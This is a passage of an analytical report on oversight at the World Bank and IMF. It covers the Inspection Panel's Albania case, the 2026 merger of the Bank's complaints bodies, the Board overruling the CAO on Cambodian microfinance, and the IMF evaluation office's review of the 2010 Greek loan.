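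The false sentence had gone uncorrected for more than two years before the families complained, and the directors who welcomed the agreement had not asked to see it. The government also demolished about 35 other structures in the project area around the same time. The Board might never have learned that it had approved the loan on a false assurance if the government had spared Jale and the owners of the other buildings had not complained.

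### Albania's objections and the Board's response

Albania's prime minister, Sali Berisha, called the report "full of falsities" and attributed it to rivalries inside the Bank. His government asked for the report's "quashing or rewriting", according to *Albania criticizes Inspection Panel report* (2009), a blog post. The government objected that the Panel had exaggerated its role and implied corruption without proof.

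The second objection had some merit. The Panel had reported allegations that officials were clearing the site for a private tourist resort. It said it did not evaluate them, but added that the selective demolitions seemed to support them. Berisha and Malltezi denied wrongdoing, and the Bank later stated that its investigators were not examining any government official, project coordinator or Bank employee for corruption. Kiene confirmed that the Panel's mandate did not cover corruption. Still, the Panel based its main findings on the letters, the photographs and the Board transcript, not on the corruption allegations.

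The World Bank suspended the project on January 9, 2009. In its formal response to the Panel, management said the Bank did so because Albania had refused to write a halt to demolitions into the loan agreement. Management also admitted "a serious breakdown" of its accountability and oversight, and thanked the Panel for pointing out the errors. It did not concede that the resettlement policy had applied, and called the relevant rules ambiguous.

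Zoellick had told the directors on December 1 that misrepresentation to the Panel or the Board was "unacceptable". He asked White to extend his inquiry and had the Department of Institutional Integrity, the Bank's internal investigators, open another. He made this public only on February 9, hours after Fox News had published the leaked Panel report, according to its article *World Bank President Orders Investigation of Project That Destroyed Powerless Albanian Village*. When the Board met on February 17, Zoellick called the Bank's record on the project "appalling" in a statement (World Bank, 2009).

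The United States was equally critical. In its position paper for the meeting, the U.S. Treasury's *Albania* (2009), it argued that the directors might not have approved the project if management had not misled them. It found the legal note unconvincing, and it wanted the Bank to hold those responsible accountable. It also shared Albania's concern that the Panel should stay within its mandate, and asked for great care in presenting allegations of corruption.

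As in Qinghai, the Panel had the largest shareholder's support when it defied management. The directors also had their own interest in this dispute, because management had misled both them and the Panel.

The affair led the Bank to check the appraisal documents of 1,550 projects. According to the U.S. Treasury, the review found nothing as serious as the Albanian case, but managers referred seven projects for further investigation. In another 75, the appraisal document did not match the loan agreement.

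### Reassignments without a finding of misconduct

Days before the Board met, *The World Bank's Mess in Albania* (McCarthy 2009) argued that management, not lower-level staff, should answer for the failures. It was a joint post for the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank. In February the internal investigators found in a draft report that at least eight staff members and managers had performed poorly. The Bank moved six people to technical or non-managerial jobs and added critical evaluations to the records of eight. In June the investigators said they had found no evidence of misconduct.

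The former country director and the former country manager for Albania challenged their treatment before the World Bank Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes at the Bank. The Tribunal found that the Bank had acted in haste, on the basis of a confidential draft that neither had been allowed to answer. It let both reassignments stand but canceled the evaluations, and awarded $120,000 to the director and $100,000 to the manager, plus legal costs. It also observed that the Bank had apparently not questioned the performance of other managers with clear responsibilities for the project.

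In both judgments, the tribunal concluded that responsibility at the Bank was spread so widely that individual accountability was diluted, sometimes "to the vanishing point". It held central management responsible for this. The Panel had shown that the Bank misled its Board, but three further inquiries did not establish who was to blame.

### What the families received

The action plan that the Board discussed in February 2009 included no compensation for the families. The Bank would cover their legal costs if they sued the Albanian government, and an independent observer would monitor the cases. If the process proved unsatisfactory, the Bank could choose to help them directly. The Bank also supported a study of how demolitions affected vulnerable people along the coast. By June 2010 it had resumed lending to the project, without the land-use planning, according to the World Bank's *Progress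 Report No. 3* (2011).

All nine families sued. Two won compensation from the government, one of them only in part, and the last case ended in defeat in November 2022, more than 15 years after the demolitions. The World Bank's *Final Progress Report on the Implementation of the Management Action Plan* (2023) attributes most of the defeats to rulings that the houses were illegal and that the government had followed the proper process. It mentions no compensation from the Bank.

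In 2009 the Bank announced that management agreed with the Panel that the project was linked to the demolitions. In a footnote to the 2023 report, management wrote that the removal of the houses "was not required or supported by the project".

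## The Inspection Panel's record and its merger, 2017–2026

The Panel had received 186 complaints by May 2026, about six a year, including the one from the Albanian families. In the decade after the 1999 clarification, the Board approved every investigation the Panel recommended, so the small number of complaints probably limited the Panel's work more than the Board's vote did.

### Few complaints and slow remedies

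The most recent comparison with similar bodies comes from a two-person task force that the World Bank Group's boards appointed in September 2025 to advise on merging their complaints bodies. The World Bank (2026) published the task force's draft report in March.

| Complaints body | Budget, fiscal year 2026 | Open cases | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection Panel | $5.36 million | 10 | 10 |
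| World Bank Dispute Resolution Service | $4.83 million | 4 | 9 |
| CAO | $15.15 million | 46 | 43 |
| Asian Development Bank | $3.9 million | 24 | 9 |
| Inter-American Development Bank | $4.4 million | 22 | 14 |
| European Bank for Reconstruction and Development | $3.3 million | 31 | 15 |
| African Development Bank | $0.9 million | 24 | 10 |

The CAO, which covers the Group's private-sector lending and insurance, had more than four times as many open cases as the Panel on less than three times the budget. Budget per case is a crude measure, as the task force warned. Eighteen of the CAO's cases were only being monitored, and a body that works worldwide pays more for travel and interpreters than a regional one. But the Panel wasn't short of money, since it spent roughly 10 to 15 percent less than its budget in fiscal years 2022 to 2025.

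This is partly because people do not know the Panel exists, and borrowing governments have no duty to tell them. The World Bank task force noted that an online search for how to complain could give different results depending on the wording. The CAO has the same problem, since the companies it covers have no such duty either, but its entry rules are simpler. Before going to the Panel, people must raise the matter with management and give it a chance to respond.

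Many complaints go no further than management. The Bank's Grievance Redress Service, which managers run, handles hundreds a year, and its public register lists little more than the project and date of each active complaint. The Panel regards itself as a "last resort" and feared that looser rules would flood it with these cases. The task force disagreed, pointing out that people may already leave other procedures before exhausting them and that comparable banks had mostly given up the idea of a last resort. It also took the service's large caseload as a sign that many people were willing to deal with management directly.

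Remedies are harder to count than complaints. The task force examined nine cases and interviewed people on several sides of them, but it did not conduct a formal evaluation, and its judgments partly reflect its members' own experience with such bodies. It concluded that findings of non-compliance had led management to act in numerous Panel cases. This can take years. The task force's sample included two Panel investigations, one of a coastal project in Togo and one of a road in Bolivia. The Panel registered the complaints in September 2021 and January 2023 respectively, and management was still carrying out both action plans in March 2026.

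A completed plan may also miss what mattered most to the people who complained. One complainant told the task force that this had happened in a Panel case. The CAO at least surveys the participants in its mediated disputes. In 23 cases between 2017 and 2024, community members and companies both rated the process and its outcome at about 7 to 8 out of 10, while non-governmental organizations that had complained gave about 5 to 7. The respondents had agreed to negotiate, so their scores are weak evidence about the views of those who wanted an investigation.

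### The reforms of 2020 and 2025

The Board began reviewing the Panel's powers in 2017 but did not agree on changes until 2020, after what Devex, a development news site, called a two-year standoff. In higher-risk cases, the Panel could now recommend checking whether management was carrying out its action plans, but it needed the Board's approval to make the check. The Board also created the Dispute Resolution Service to mediate between complainants and borrowers, and placed the service and the Panel within a new World Bank Accountability Mechanism with its own secretary.

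Experts interviewed by Devex had mixed views of the reforms. Margaux Day of Accountability Counsel, an advocacy group that helps communities bring complaints, called them a "watershed moment" but said the risk lay in how the Bank carried them out. Others pointed out that the Bank's complaints bodies still had weaker powers than those of most other development lenders.

Mediation could begin only after the Panel had recommended an investigation and the Board had authorized it. The new service then had 30 working days to offer mediation, and the parties had 12 months to reach an agreement, or 18 at most. If they failed, the case went back to the Panel. The World Bank task force thought that offering mediation this late discouraged settlements, because people who have just heard that the Bank may have broken its rules have reason to prefer an investigation. In the two mediated cases it studied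 closely, the deadline helped the parties reach agreement but left some issues for them to negotiate afterwards.

An external review team that examined the new system in 2024 also criticized this order and recommended simpler admission rules. In early 2025 the Board responded mainly by changing the reporting lines, and it did not simplify the admission rules. According to the Inspection Panel, the Board abolished the secretary's post and made the Panel and the mediation service parallel units, each reporting to the Board, with an executive secretary to support both. The task force later found that this change had considerably reduced friction between the two units. In *World Bank Announces Changes to its Accountability System* (2025), Accountability Counsel also called for action on the review team's other proposals, including stronger monitoring by the Panel and better outreach to affected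 communities.

In both rounds the Board kept its most important controls. In March 2026 the Panel still needed the Board's approval to investigate, and it still could not recommend remedies, although the complaints bodies of the other development banks could. The Board also made the final decision on how to interpret the Panel's rules. Management had recently challenged the Panel for admitting a cross-border complaint and for its handling of another whose complainants had not contacted management in time, and both disputes reached the Board. The World Bank task force wrote that the Board may direct the Panel in interpreting its mandate "and has exercised that authority".

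Borrowing governments have seats on the Board, so they help decide the powers of the Panel that examines their projects. The private companies that borrow from the IFC have no seats, which may help explain why the CAO has had the broader mandate.

### The CAO and the Bridge schools in Kenya

The CAO's head can open a case without a complaint, and did so in September 2020 over Bridge International Academies, a chain of low-cost private schools in Kenya that the IFC had financed. The case centered on gender-based violence. Pupils are unlikely to know which investor in Washington to complain to, and families may fear the consequences of speaking out. Complaints about Learn Capital, an investment firm whose case the CAO has combined with this one, came only in October 2023, so a body that had to wait for them would have started three years later.

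The Panel has also investigated gender-based violence, in a case about a road project in Uganda, but only because somebody complained.

The CAO had more freedom to open a case, but the Bridge case still moved slowly. The IFC's response and action plan followed in 2024, and the plan was still under way in March 2026. The IFC had by then ended its investment, which was a larger obstacle because it can threaten to withhold money from a current client but has little leverage over a former one. The CAO could find that the IFC had broken its own policies and recommend a remedy, but that did not settle whether the IFC should act, and pay, without the company.

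The World Bank task force counted such cases among the CAO's most difficult. It thought the decisions on the Bridge plan, together with the IFC's new rules on leaving investments responsibly and a trial framework for remedial action, might reduce future disagreements. The World Bank itself has less of this problem with its borrowers, because it usually lends to the same governments for decades.

### The arguments for and against a merger

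The task force's two members were David Fairman and Charles Di Leva, a former senior Bank manager for environmental and social standards, according to the World Bank's *Task Force Mandate* (2026). Their draft judged that all three bodies were working effectively overall and acknowledged that merging them might not be urgent. Given these findings, Stephanie Amoako of Accountability Counsel asked whether a merger would improve outcomes, in the organization's *World Bank weighs consolidating its three accountability mechanisms*.

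The best argument for merging was that the Bank was already combining the work these bodies examine. It had begun to put environmental and social staff from its public and private arms into common teams, so the same people could have to answer to two complaints bodies with different rules. Projects financed by both arms were also becoming more important. When people complained about the Nachtigal hydropower dam in Cameroon, the CAO, the Bank's mediation service and the African Development Bank's complaints body had to run one mediation together, each under its own policy.

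The Bank and the IFC were both to finance a hydropower project in Bhutan, and the Board decided in advance that the Panel would handle all complaints about it. The Board extended the Panel's usual time limit to match the CAO's and said the arrangement set no precedent. Amoako and a co-author objected in TriplePundit's *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (2026) that the decision had denied local people access to the CAO. They were right that this was a loss, since the Panel, unlike the CAO, cannot start an inquiry itself or recommend a remedy. A merged body could avoid such bargaining over individual projects, but only if its policy gave people the stronger of the two sets of rights.

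Easier access was a weaker reason to merge, because the Bank could have created a single web page for complaints while keeping three separate bodies. Everyone the task force consulted supported such a page. A merger would not by itself produce common standards either. The World Bank and the IFC still apply different environmental and social policies, although the task force considered these similar enough for the same investigators to work with both.

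The World Bank draft set out three possible structures:

1. Three separate bodies would share a web page and some staff, and align more of their rules.
2. A single body would have two heads, one for investigations, who would chair a panel of three, and one for mediation.
3. A single body would have one head over everything, with or without a panel of experts to advise on investigations.

The Inter-American Development Bank had tried something close to the second structure from 2010 to 2012. The two sides came into conflict, the bank's board had to mediate, and the bank later replaced the arrangement with a single head. The Asian Development Bank has two heads who appear to work without conflict, but the one responsible for mediation reports to the bank's president and so is less independent of management.

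The Panel wanted to keep three equal members, with a rotating chair who would also lead the merged body. Its supporters argued that three people can back one another under pressure. All three sign a report, so a government or manager who wants to discredit it has to challenge the reputations of three people instead of one. Their staggered terms also make it harder to replace all three at once.

The task force called the Panel's proposal unworkable because someone who leads investigations would have trouble appearing neutral as the head of mediation, an objection the 2024 reviewers had also raised. It also wanted continuity. The CAO had had three heads since 1999, while the Panel had had 15 chairs since 1993. The task force found no evidence that the CAO's head had been less independent than the Panel or that the CAO's reports were worse.

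That comparison is useful but does not settle the matter, because the danger of a single head is that so much depends on one person. In the task force's version with an advisory panel, the head would have the final say on opening investigations and would clear every investigation report. The head could also choose which panel members worked on a case, or use none of them. Anyone able to influence the head could affect every case, whereas a member of the Inspection Panel who gave in to pressure would still have to persuade two colleagues.

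Under the same plan, the new head and Bank management would jointly lead the group that wrote the merged body's policy, as had happened with the CAO's policy in 2021. Management would have had a large part in writing the rules for investigations of its own conduct, though the Board would have had to approve them.

Supporters and critics agreed that much would depend on the merger's details. Devex's *World Bank pledges ‘no regression’ as it weighs accountability overhaul* reports that India's executive director, Parameswaran Iyer, promised "no dilution, no regression" at a public event in October 2025. The Bank Information Center, a Washington group that monitors the Bank, argued in *The World Bank Group has a rare chance to fix its accountability* that the merger could improve remedy for harmed communities if it strengthened existing protections.

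On June 8, 2026, the boards approved a single body led by a Director General with the rank of vice president. The World Bank (2026) announced that the new body would report directly to the boards, and that "non-regression" would guide a policy still to be written. In the meantime, the existing bodies would continue under their own rules.

The public saw the task force's final report only after the vote. Dustin Schäfer of Urgewald, a German campaign group, complained in the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* that outsiders therefore could not check what had changed since the draft "or whose interests prevailed". He also thought the staff of the three bodies had played far too small a part in the redesign. Schäfer is a campaigner, but he wrote his doctorate on the Inspection Panel. His complaint about the timing is strong, because a consultation loses much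 of its value if the people consulted cannot compare the final advice with the draft before the decision.

### The Board overrules the CAO on Cambodia

Fifteen days after approving the merger, the Board rejected the main finding of a CAO investigation. The case began in 2022 with a complaint on behalf of 18 Cambodians who had borrowed from microfinance lenders, which make small loans to people with little access to banks. The case concerned 13 IFC investments in six lenders.

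In June 2023, after a seven-month review, the CAO concluded that the complaint deserved an investigation, and the Board gave itself until July 28 to uphold or overturn that decision, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The investigation went ahead, and its 142-page report, as summarized by Human Rights Watch (2026), described extensive harm and found that the IFC had not met its obligations under its own sustainability policy. Borrowers lost land and livelihoods, and the investigators also reported hunger, a higher risk of suicide and threats of retaliation.

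IFC management argued that the policies the CAO had cited did not cover microfinance in this way (Dooley, 2026, *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance*, International Consortium of Investigative Journalists). The Board sided with management, stating on June 24 that there had been "no policy noncompliance" (IFC, 2026). It still approved a "Special Management Action Plan" for the 18 borrowers, under which the IFC would hire a local facilitator to help them seek changes such as restructured loans or deferred repayments. The IFC would also support creating a financial ombudsman in Cambodia.

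The Board approves the IFC's policies, so it can reasonably claim the authority to decide what they cover, and it did not leave the complainants without help. But it announced its interpretation after the CAO had spent years on an investigation that the Board could have ended in 2023. The same directors who had approved the IFC's business would also decide what its rules had meant and whether it had broken them.

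The Board then told the CAO to suspend its other cases on consumer protection in microfinance and to accept no new ones until the directors had discussed the policy. The CAO (2026) published the instructions on July 6 with a list of ten related cases, nine in Cambodia and one in Rwanda. The Board also told the CAO to ask 11 other complainants in Cambodia whether they would accept the same help as the first 18 "without pursuing an investigation". The directors postponed deciding whether the policy should cover such borrowers until the IFC next updated it.

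The campaign group Bank Information Center called the decision unprecedented and a "coup" against the CAO in its *Statement on the World Bank Group Board’s Interference with Independent Accountability* (2026). "Coup" is an exaggeration, since the CAO kept its staff, its other cases and the job of monitoring the special plan. But the order did more damage than the disagreement over one report, because it closed a whole category of complaints, whereas in the 1990s the Board had blocked individual investigations by the Panel.

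It also weakened the IFC's argument in the *Jam* case that people could go to the CAO instead of suing. Microfinance borrowers could no longer take consumer-protection complaints to the CAO.

The Board's statement does not record how individual directors voted, so it does not show whether the major shareholders led the decision or merely accepted it. Either way, the case shows a limit to the CAO's independence. The CAO investigated and published a finding that management disputed, and the Board prevented that finding from having its usual effect.

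### A new head and an unwritten policy

The day after the Board's statement, the CAO's head, Janine Ferretti, announced that she would leave on August 1. She linked her decision to the Board's but did not criticize the directors directly (Ferretti 2026, *Announcement of Resignation of CAO Director General, Janine Ferretti*).

The boards chose the Panel's chair, Ibrahim Pam, to run the CAO as well from August 2 (CAO, 2026). They also chose Sabine Bernabè, who already led the Bank's evaluation office, to head the mediation service (World Bank, 2026). Both were to serve until the new Director General was appointed. Pam was therefore leading both investigating bodies before the merged body had a policy.

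The new post of Director General has stronger formal protection than some comparable jobs. The boards will appoint the Director General for a non-renewable five-year term, and the holder cannot work for the World Bank Group afterwards, according to CAO's *Announcement of Recruitment Process* (2026). Only the boards can remove the Director General, and only for cause, whereas the IMF's Executive Board can dismiss the head of its evaluation office at any time.

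These rules would not have helped Ferretti in June, because they protect the head's position and the Board could overrule her finding without dismissing her. Only the new policy could protect the head's findings, for example by stating whether the directors may reject one and requiring them to publish their reasons.

The selection is also in dispute. The CAO's policy provides for civil society representatives on the committee that selects its head, and the task force recommended including them this time. Accountability Counsel (2026) reported that 45 organizations asked the boards for an open process in June. The number later passed 50. Applications closed on September 3.

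The vacancy notice, *Director General, WBG Independent Accountability Mechanism* (2026), gives some indication of what the merged body may look like. A copy appears on the job board of Flourish Ventures, an investment firm, listed under CGAP, a financial-inclusion partnership based at the Bank. The notice mentions a roster of outside experts and seven policy principles that the boards have decided on, but no standing panel. For private projects, investigators will assess the harm and recommend remedies where appropriate. For public ones, the notice mentions only an assessment of whether the Bank followed its policies and procedures. If the final policy keeps that distinction, a family displaced by a government's road could still receive only a finding, while a family displaced by a private company's dam could also receive a recommendation.

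## The IMF's evaluators and the euro area loans, 2010–2016

Unlike the Inspection Panel, which can act only after someone complains, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office (IEO) chooses its own subjects. In early 2015 it began to examine the Fund's most criticized decision of the euro area crisis, the 2010 loan to Greece. Several governments that shaped the loan's terms were major shareholders in the Fund.

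### The founding of the office

The IMF was the last of the big international lenders to set up an independent evaluation office. According to the Independent Evaluation Office's *Independent Evaluation at the IMF*, some executive directors proposed one in the late 1980s, and in 1992 the managing director asked a staff task force to study the idea. The task force recommended an office whose head would report to the managing director. Some directors wanted the head to answer to the Board instead. The managing director promised a revised proposal but never presented one.

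From 1996 to 1999 the Board tried hiring outside experts for single studies. It commissioned three and published them all. But the Board chose both the topics and the experts, and outsiders came to believe that it was avoiding sensitive subjects and strong critics. Some of the experts also knew little about how the Fund worked, and nobody followed up on their recommendations.

The finance ministers of the Group of Seven (G7) large advanced economies had been calling for a permanent office since 1995. Campaigners angered by the Fund's handling of crises in East Asia, Latin America and Russia added to the pressure, and demonstrators had begun to gather at its annual meetings. The Board agreed in 2000 to create the IEO, which opened in 2001. Thomas Bernes, who had chaired the directors' group that proposed it and later ran the office, recalled that the directors believed they lacked the means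 to hold management to account and felt that staff were not open with them. They wanted a check on management, and had less reason to want one on the governments they represented.

### Staff, money and publication

The director of the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office serves a single term and cannot join the Fund's regular staff afterwards, but the rules for other employees are looser. Under the office's *Terms of Reference*, most full-time personnel must come from outside the Fund. Those from inside may return to their old department within six years, and outsiders may apply for Fund jobs after three. An evaluator may therefore be criticizing former and future colleagues. But if Fund staff could not return, the office might struggle to recruit economists who know the Fund well.

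The employment ban also covers only jobs the director takes after leaving the office. In October 2022 the Board chose one of its own members, Pablo Moreno, to direct the office that evaluates the Board's decisions, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *IMF's Independent Evaluation Office appoints new director and releases 2023 work plan* (2022).

The Board reviews the director's work program but does not approve it. The office's budget was about $6 million a year in fiscal years 2016 to 2018, roughly 0.5 percent of the Fund's total, and the office had 15 posts in July 2017, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *2017 Annual Report* (2017). The World Bank's evaluation group had 1.2 percent of the bank's budget, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Guide to the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office* (2015).

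There is a "strong presumption" that the IEO will publish its reports promptly. The Board can prevent publication in exceptional circumstances, and the IEO may not disclose what a government told the Fund in confidence unless that government consents.

### The loan to Greece

In October 2009 a new Greek government announced that the year's budget deficit would be about 12.8 percent of national income, not 3.6 percent as previously estimated. Lenders demanded rising interest rates, and on April 23, 2010, Greece asked for help. The IMF committed €30 billion and euro area governments €80 billion, although Greece drew only about two-thirds of the IMF's share before a second loan replaced the first in 2012. The European Commission negotiated for those governments in consultation with the European Central Bank, and these two institutions and the IMF became known as the troika.

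The Fund committed 26.4 billion special drawing rights (SDR), its unit of account, to Greece. This was 3,212 percent of Greece's quota, the contribution each member makes to the Fund, which determines how much it can normally borrow. The normal limit was 600 percent of quota over the life of a loan. The previous record was South Korea's 1,938 percent in 1997.

Since 2002, a country that wanted to borrow beyond the Fund's limits had needed to meet four criteria. The second was a "high probability" that its public debt was sustainable, meaning that it could keep paying what it owed. The Board had adopted the criteria to make the Fund less "vulnerable to pressure" to lend when prospects were poor. A country that failed the debt test could restructure its debt, with creditors accepting smaller or later payments, and then borrow from the Fund.

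The main account of what happened next is the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The IMF and the Crises in Greece, Ireland, and Portugal* (2016). Senior staff disagreed about whether Greece passed the test. Some thought it could recover without restructuring its debt if it acted firmly. Others doubted that the debt was sustainable and wanted an orderly restructuring. Still others shared those doubts but thought a restructuring was impossible before a large payment fell due in May, or too dangerous so soon after the collapse of Lehman Brothers. Europe had no rescue fund at the time to protect other countries if the panic spread.

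By then European policymakers had decided against restructuring Greece's debt. The Commission, the European Central Bank and some euro area governments firmly opposed it, and Greece had accepted this as a condition of their help. They did not invite the Fund to take part until late March. A former senior staff member told the IEO that "the train had already left the station". The managing director, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, went along with their decision.

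The lending rule still barred the loan, so management asked the Board to change it. The Fund's legal counsel advised that an exception for Greece alone would violate the principle of treating members equally. Staff therefore wrote an exemption for any country whose debt sustainability was uncertain, if there was "a high risk of international systemic spillovers". They put it in two sentences of the paper proposing the Greek loan.

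The directors had no warning. A note of April 15 had given them a preliminary assessment that Greece met all four criteria, and the IEO found no written evidence that staff corrected this before issuing the loan paper. Few directors understood what the two sentences meant until a fellow director raised the matter at the May 9 meeting. The Board approved the loan and the new rule together.

The rule change was a compromise inside the Fund that let senior staff who doubted that Greece's debt was sustainable support the loan while putting their doubts on record. European governments did not ask for the change, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, but it was necessary only because they had ruled out restructuring.

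Avoiding a restructuring let private creditors reduce their holdings of Greek debt as official lenders replaced them. By the time the debt was restructured in 2012, private creditors held less of it and so could absorb less of the losses. By 2013 the Greek economy was 23 percent smaller than in 2009, and unemployment had risen from 9.6 to 27.5 percent. Nobody can say how much of this an earlier restructuring would have prevented, since Greece would have needed deep budget cuts anyway.

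The Fund's own staff had criticized the decision before the IEO did. Their review, published in 2013, concluded that Greece would have done better with an early restructuring, but that the European lenders had refused to accept one. The IEO mainly added an account of how the Fund had made its decisions and whom it had consulted.

### Who had influence over the decisions

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office concluded that the Executive Board played only a "perfunctory" part in the main decisions. An earlier draft had called the Board's part "pro forma". The Fund's policy on very large loans required management to consult the directors early. But staff briefed them on the details of the Greek and Irish agreements on the day staff announced them, and on Portugal's three days before. Some directors complained that they had learned more from the press.

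Some governments knew more than others. Euro area governments were lending their own money, so their directors may have had information that the rest of the Board lacked. In Ireland, Fund staff wanted certain large creditors of the failed banks to bear some of the losses, but the European partners overruled the staff. Management discussed the question with the G7 finance ministers but did not consult the Board. The Fund commonly talks to major shareholders in a crisis, but in this case those talks replaced a discussion by the Board, which represents every member.

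The Board might have reached the same decisions if management had consulted it properly. Members with a majority of the votes preferred not to restructure Greece's debt, and the largest advanced economies supported the outcome in both countries. The IEO acknowledged that earlier involvement "might or might not have led to a different decision", but objected that management had in effect excluded part of the membership.

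The IEO also thought the troika had exposed staff to political pressure. Normally, Fund staff form their own view and then negotiate with the borrower, and governments have their say when the Board votes. In the troika, staff had to agree on a position with the Commission before approaching the borrower, and the Commission needed the support of the lending governments. Interviews and some internal papers suggested that staff "occasionally felt pressured to accept a less-than-ideal outcome".

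The evidence is mixed on whether governments altered the IMF staff's advice. Each member of the troika had a veto, and European officials complained that Fund teams did not appreciate the constraints of European law, which suggests that staff often stood by their views. In the most important disputes, governments seem to have overruled the staff's advice more than they altered it.

A panel of ten outside experts met in London on April 7, 2016, to discuss a draft of the IEO's report. *Summary of Views of a High-Level Advisory Panel* (Boorman 2016) records their consensus that "Europe was treated differently". The IEO's final report was more cautious, stating that the Fund had created the "perception" of different treatment. The panel attributed the different treatment partly to Europe's exceptional power in the Fund, which had always had a European managing director and had many European directors,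 who hesitated to "wash their dirty laundry in public". It also blamed a habit of assuming that advanced countries do not have crises. The panel offered experienced judgment and no new evidence, but its members included the former managing director Michel Camdessus, so they are hard to dismiss as hostile outsiders.

### The dispute over documents

The trouble over documents goes back to early 2010, when management set up small staff groups to consider how the Fund might respond to a crisis in the euro area. Few people at the Fund knew about them. Staff also wrote many papers outside the regular channels and sometimes kept them in personal files.

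When the IEO was about to begin its evaluation in early 2015, several executive directors and other senior officials argued that it could not examine Greece. Its rules require it to avoid interfering with current programs, and Greece was still receiving a second loan, which these officials regarded as a continuation of the first. The IEO followed the majority view that it could evaluate the 2010 loan, which the second had replaced in March 2012, but it did not know how much cooperation to expect.

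Staff gave the IEO a large volume of material, but the IEO waited more than a year for some existing papers. Nobody could find written records on some sensitive matters, even after staff had searched at length. The IEO took the problem to Christine Lagarde, who had succeeded Strauss-Kahn in 2011, and staff reportedly received a message to cooperate as fully as possible.

Important papers were still missing when the advisory panel met in April 2016. Its members discussed several possible reasons, including the confidentiality rules of the Fund's European partners and the extreme sensitivity of the studies of Greek debt. Some asked who had the authority to decide which documents staff could withhold, but Boorman recorded no answer.

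Staff handed over the remaining papers in two batches. In late April, after a Board committee clarified the terms of access, they supplied documents on informal Board meetings. In late May and early June they released confidential papers on the Fund's contingency planning in 2010 and 2011. By then Lagarde had intervened at the IEO's request, and the IEO had already sent its draft to staff for comment. Staff could therefore read the evaluators' conclusions before handing over the last of the evidence. The IEO did not accuse anyone of exploiting this. Its team had only a few weeks to work through the new papers before the Board met on July 19.

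Even then, the IMF Independent Evaluation Office wrote that it "is not in a position to state that it saw all relevant documents". In some instances it could not determine who had made a decision or what information had been available, and it could not separate management's role from that of staff. It had seen only some of the secret groups' reports, so it could not say whether anyone had considered every alternative to the Greek loan, such as a smaller loan or technical advice without money.

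Management had misled the Inspection Panel in the Albanian case, but the IEO reported no false statements of that kind. The Fund also had good reason for secrecy in early 2010, when news that it was studying a Greek default could have caused a panic. The risk of panic was a much weaker reason for keeping the papers from the Fund's own evaluators five years later.

### Lagarde's reply and the Board's response

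Lagarde had been France's finance minister when the Fund approved the Greek loan, so the IEO was also evaluating decisions she had helped make on the European side. In her reply she called the euro area programs "a success, albeit a qualified one". She argued that they had given Europe time to build defenses against a wider crisis, and that Ireland, Portugal and Cyprus had returned to growth and regained access to private lenders. She conceded that the initial assumptions about Greece's growth and political support had been much too optimistic.

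Lagarde supported four of the IEO's five recommendations. The first called for procedures to limit political intervention in the Fund's technical analysis. She accepted the principle but rejected the premise, which she said the IEO had "failed to establish".

Her objection was partly justified, because much of the IEO's evidence came from interviews, and the IEO had described the pressure as potential or occasional. But the Fund's own staff had warned of similar pressure in a 2013 paper on government debt. They wrote that official creditors sometimes had an interest in accepting overly optimistic debt assessments and "pressuring the Fund to accept" them. The IEO also had to make its case without some of the relevant papers, which management had been responsible for providing.

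The Board broadly endorsed the five recommendations in July 2016, with some caveats. The IMF's *Implementation Plan in Response to the Executive Board-Endorsed Recommendations* (2017), which staff completed the following March, sets out the follow-up.

| IEO recommendation | Board's response | Planned follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Develop procedures to limit political intervention in technical analysis | Agreed that analysis should be independent, but did not support the recommendation itself | Continued improvements in analysis, such as training and tools for forecasting |
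| 2. Make sure that the Fund follows its policies and changes them only after careful deliberation | Agreed in principle; most directors thought existing checks were adequate | None |
| 3. Clarify how lending guidelines apply to countries that share a currency | Supported | A Board paper by June 2017 |
| 4. Set a policy on working with regional lenders | Supported | A Board paper by May 2017 |
| 5. Reaffirm the commitment to accountability, transparency and independent evaluation | Supported, with concern about the IEO's trouble in getting documents | A protocol on access, and permanent transcripts of informal Board meetings |

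The IEO's director, Moisés Schwartz, wrote that all five recommendations had received "full or qualified support". Management later stated in its plan that the Board had not supported the first. Some directors had seen merit in new procedures, while many had argued that political considerations could help a program succeed.

The two recommendations that might have most constrained management and the major shareholders therefore led to no new procedures. Better forecasting is useful, but it would not have addressed the main problem in May 2010, when the Board approved the loan even though several senior staff members already doubted that Greece's debt was sustainable.

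### The new protocol on access

In 2017 Lagarde sent staff a memo, *Staff Cooperation with the Independent Evaluation Office*, which replaced guidance from 2002. Staff must provide the information the IEO requests, with limited exceptions, and must accept its interviews, but they do not have to tell their supervisors. The memo also encourages them to volunteer relevant papers, and tells them not to hide information just because it may "not shine a favorable light on the Fund". If staff and the IEO disagree over access, the chair of the Board's Evaluation Committee mediates, and the IEO can appeal to the whole Board.

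This gave the IEO a clear procedure for disputes like the one in 2016, but its access to information still has gaps. The terms of reference for the IEO's director include only one exception to the right to information, for legal advice. The IMF memo adds two more, for personal data about employees and for the "zone of privacy" around management's confidential communications. If Strauss-Kahn had discussed the Greek loan privately with a European finance minister, evaluators under the new protocol might still not see the record.

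The protocol also does little about missing papers. The IMF plan added transcripts of informal Board meetings but otherwise left staff to follow existing record-keeping rules, with no new measure against keeping official papers in personal files.

### Publication six years after the loan

The IEO published its report on July 28, 2016, nine days after the Board discussed it, together with Lagarde's reply and a summary of the directors' views. The report found that management had bypassed the Board, consulted the richest members' finance ministers and been slow to provide documents.

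The IEO's report on the euro area loans is better evidence of independence from the major shareholders than the Qinghai case, in which the Inspection Panel's findings suited the United States. The United States and other large advanced economies had supported the decisions that the IEO criticized. Their directors sat on the Board, which could have dismissed the IEO's director or, in exceptional circumstances, blocked the report's publication, but did neither.

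But the IEO did not publish its findings until 2016, when those governments had less to lose from them than in earlier years. The first Greek loan had ended four years earlier, private creditors had already taken losses, and Strauss-Kahn had been gone for five years. The Board had also abolished the exemption from the lending rule that January, six months before the IEO's final report, so the report cannot have caused the change.

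The ban on interfering with current programs may have discouraged the IEO from starting earlier, but the office still waited almost three years after the first loan ended. The search for documents then took more than a year. An evaluation in 2013 could have given the Board a chance to consider the exemption while it was still in force. At least one director had asked in May 2010 for an early discussion of its implications, but the Fund did not return to the subject until 2014.

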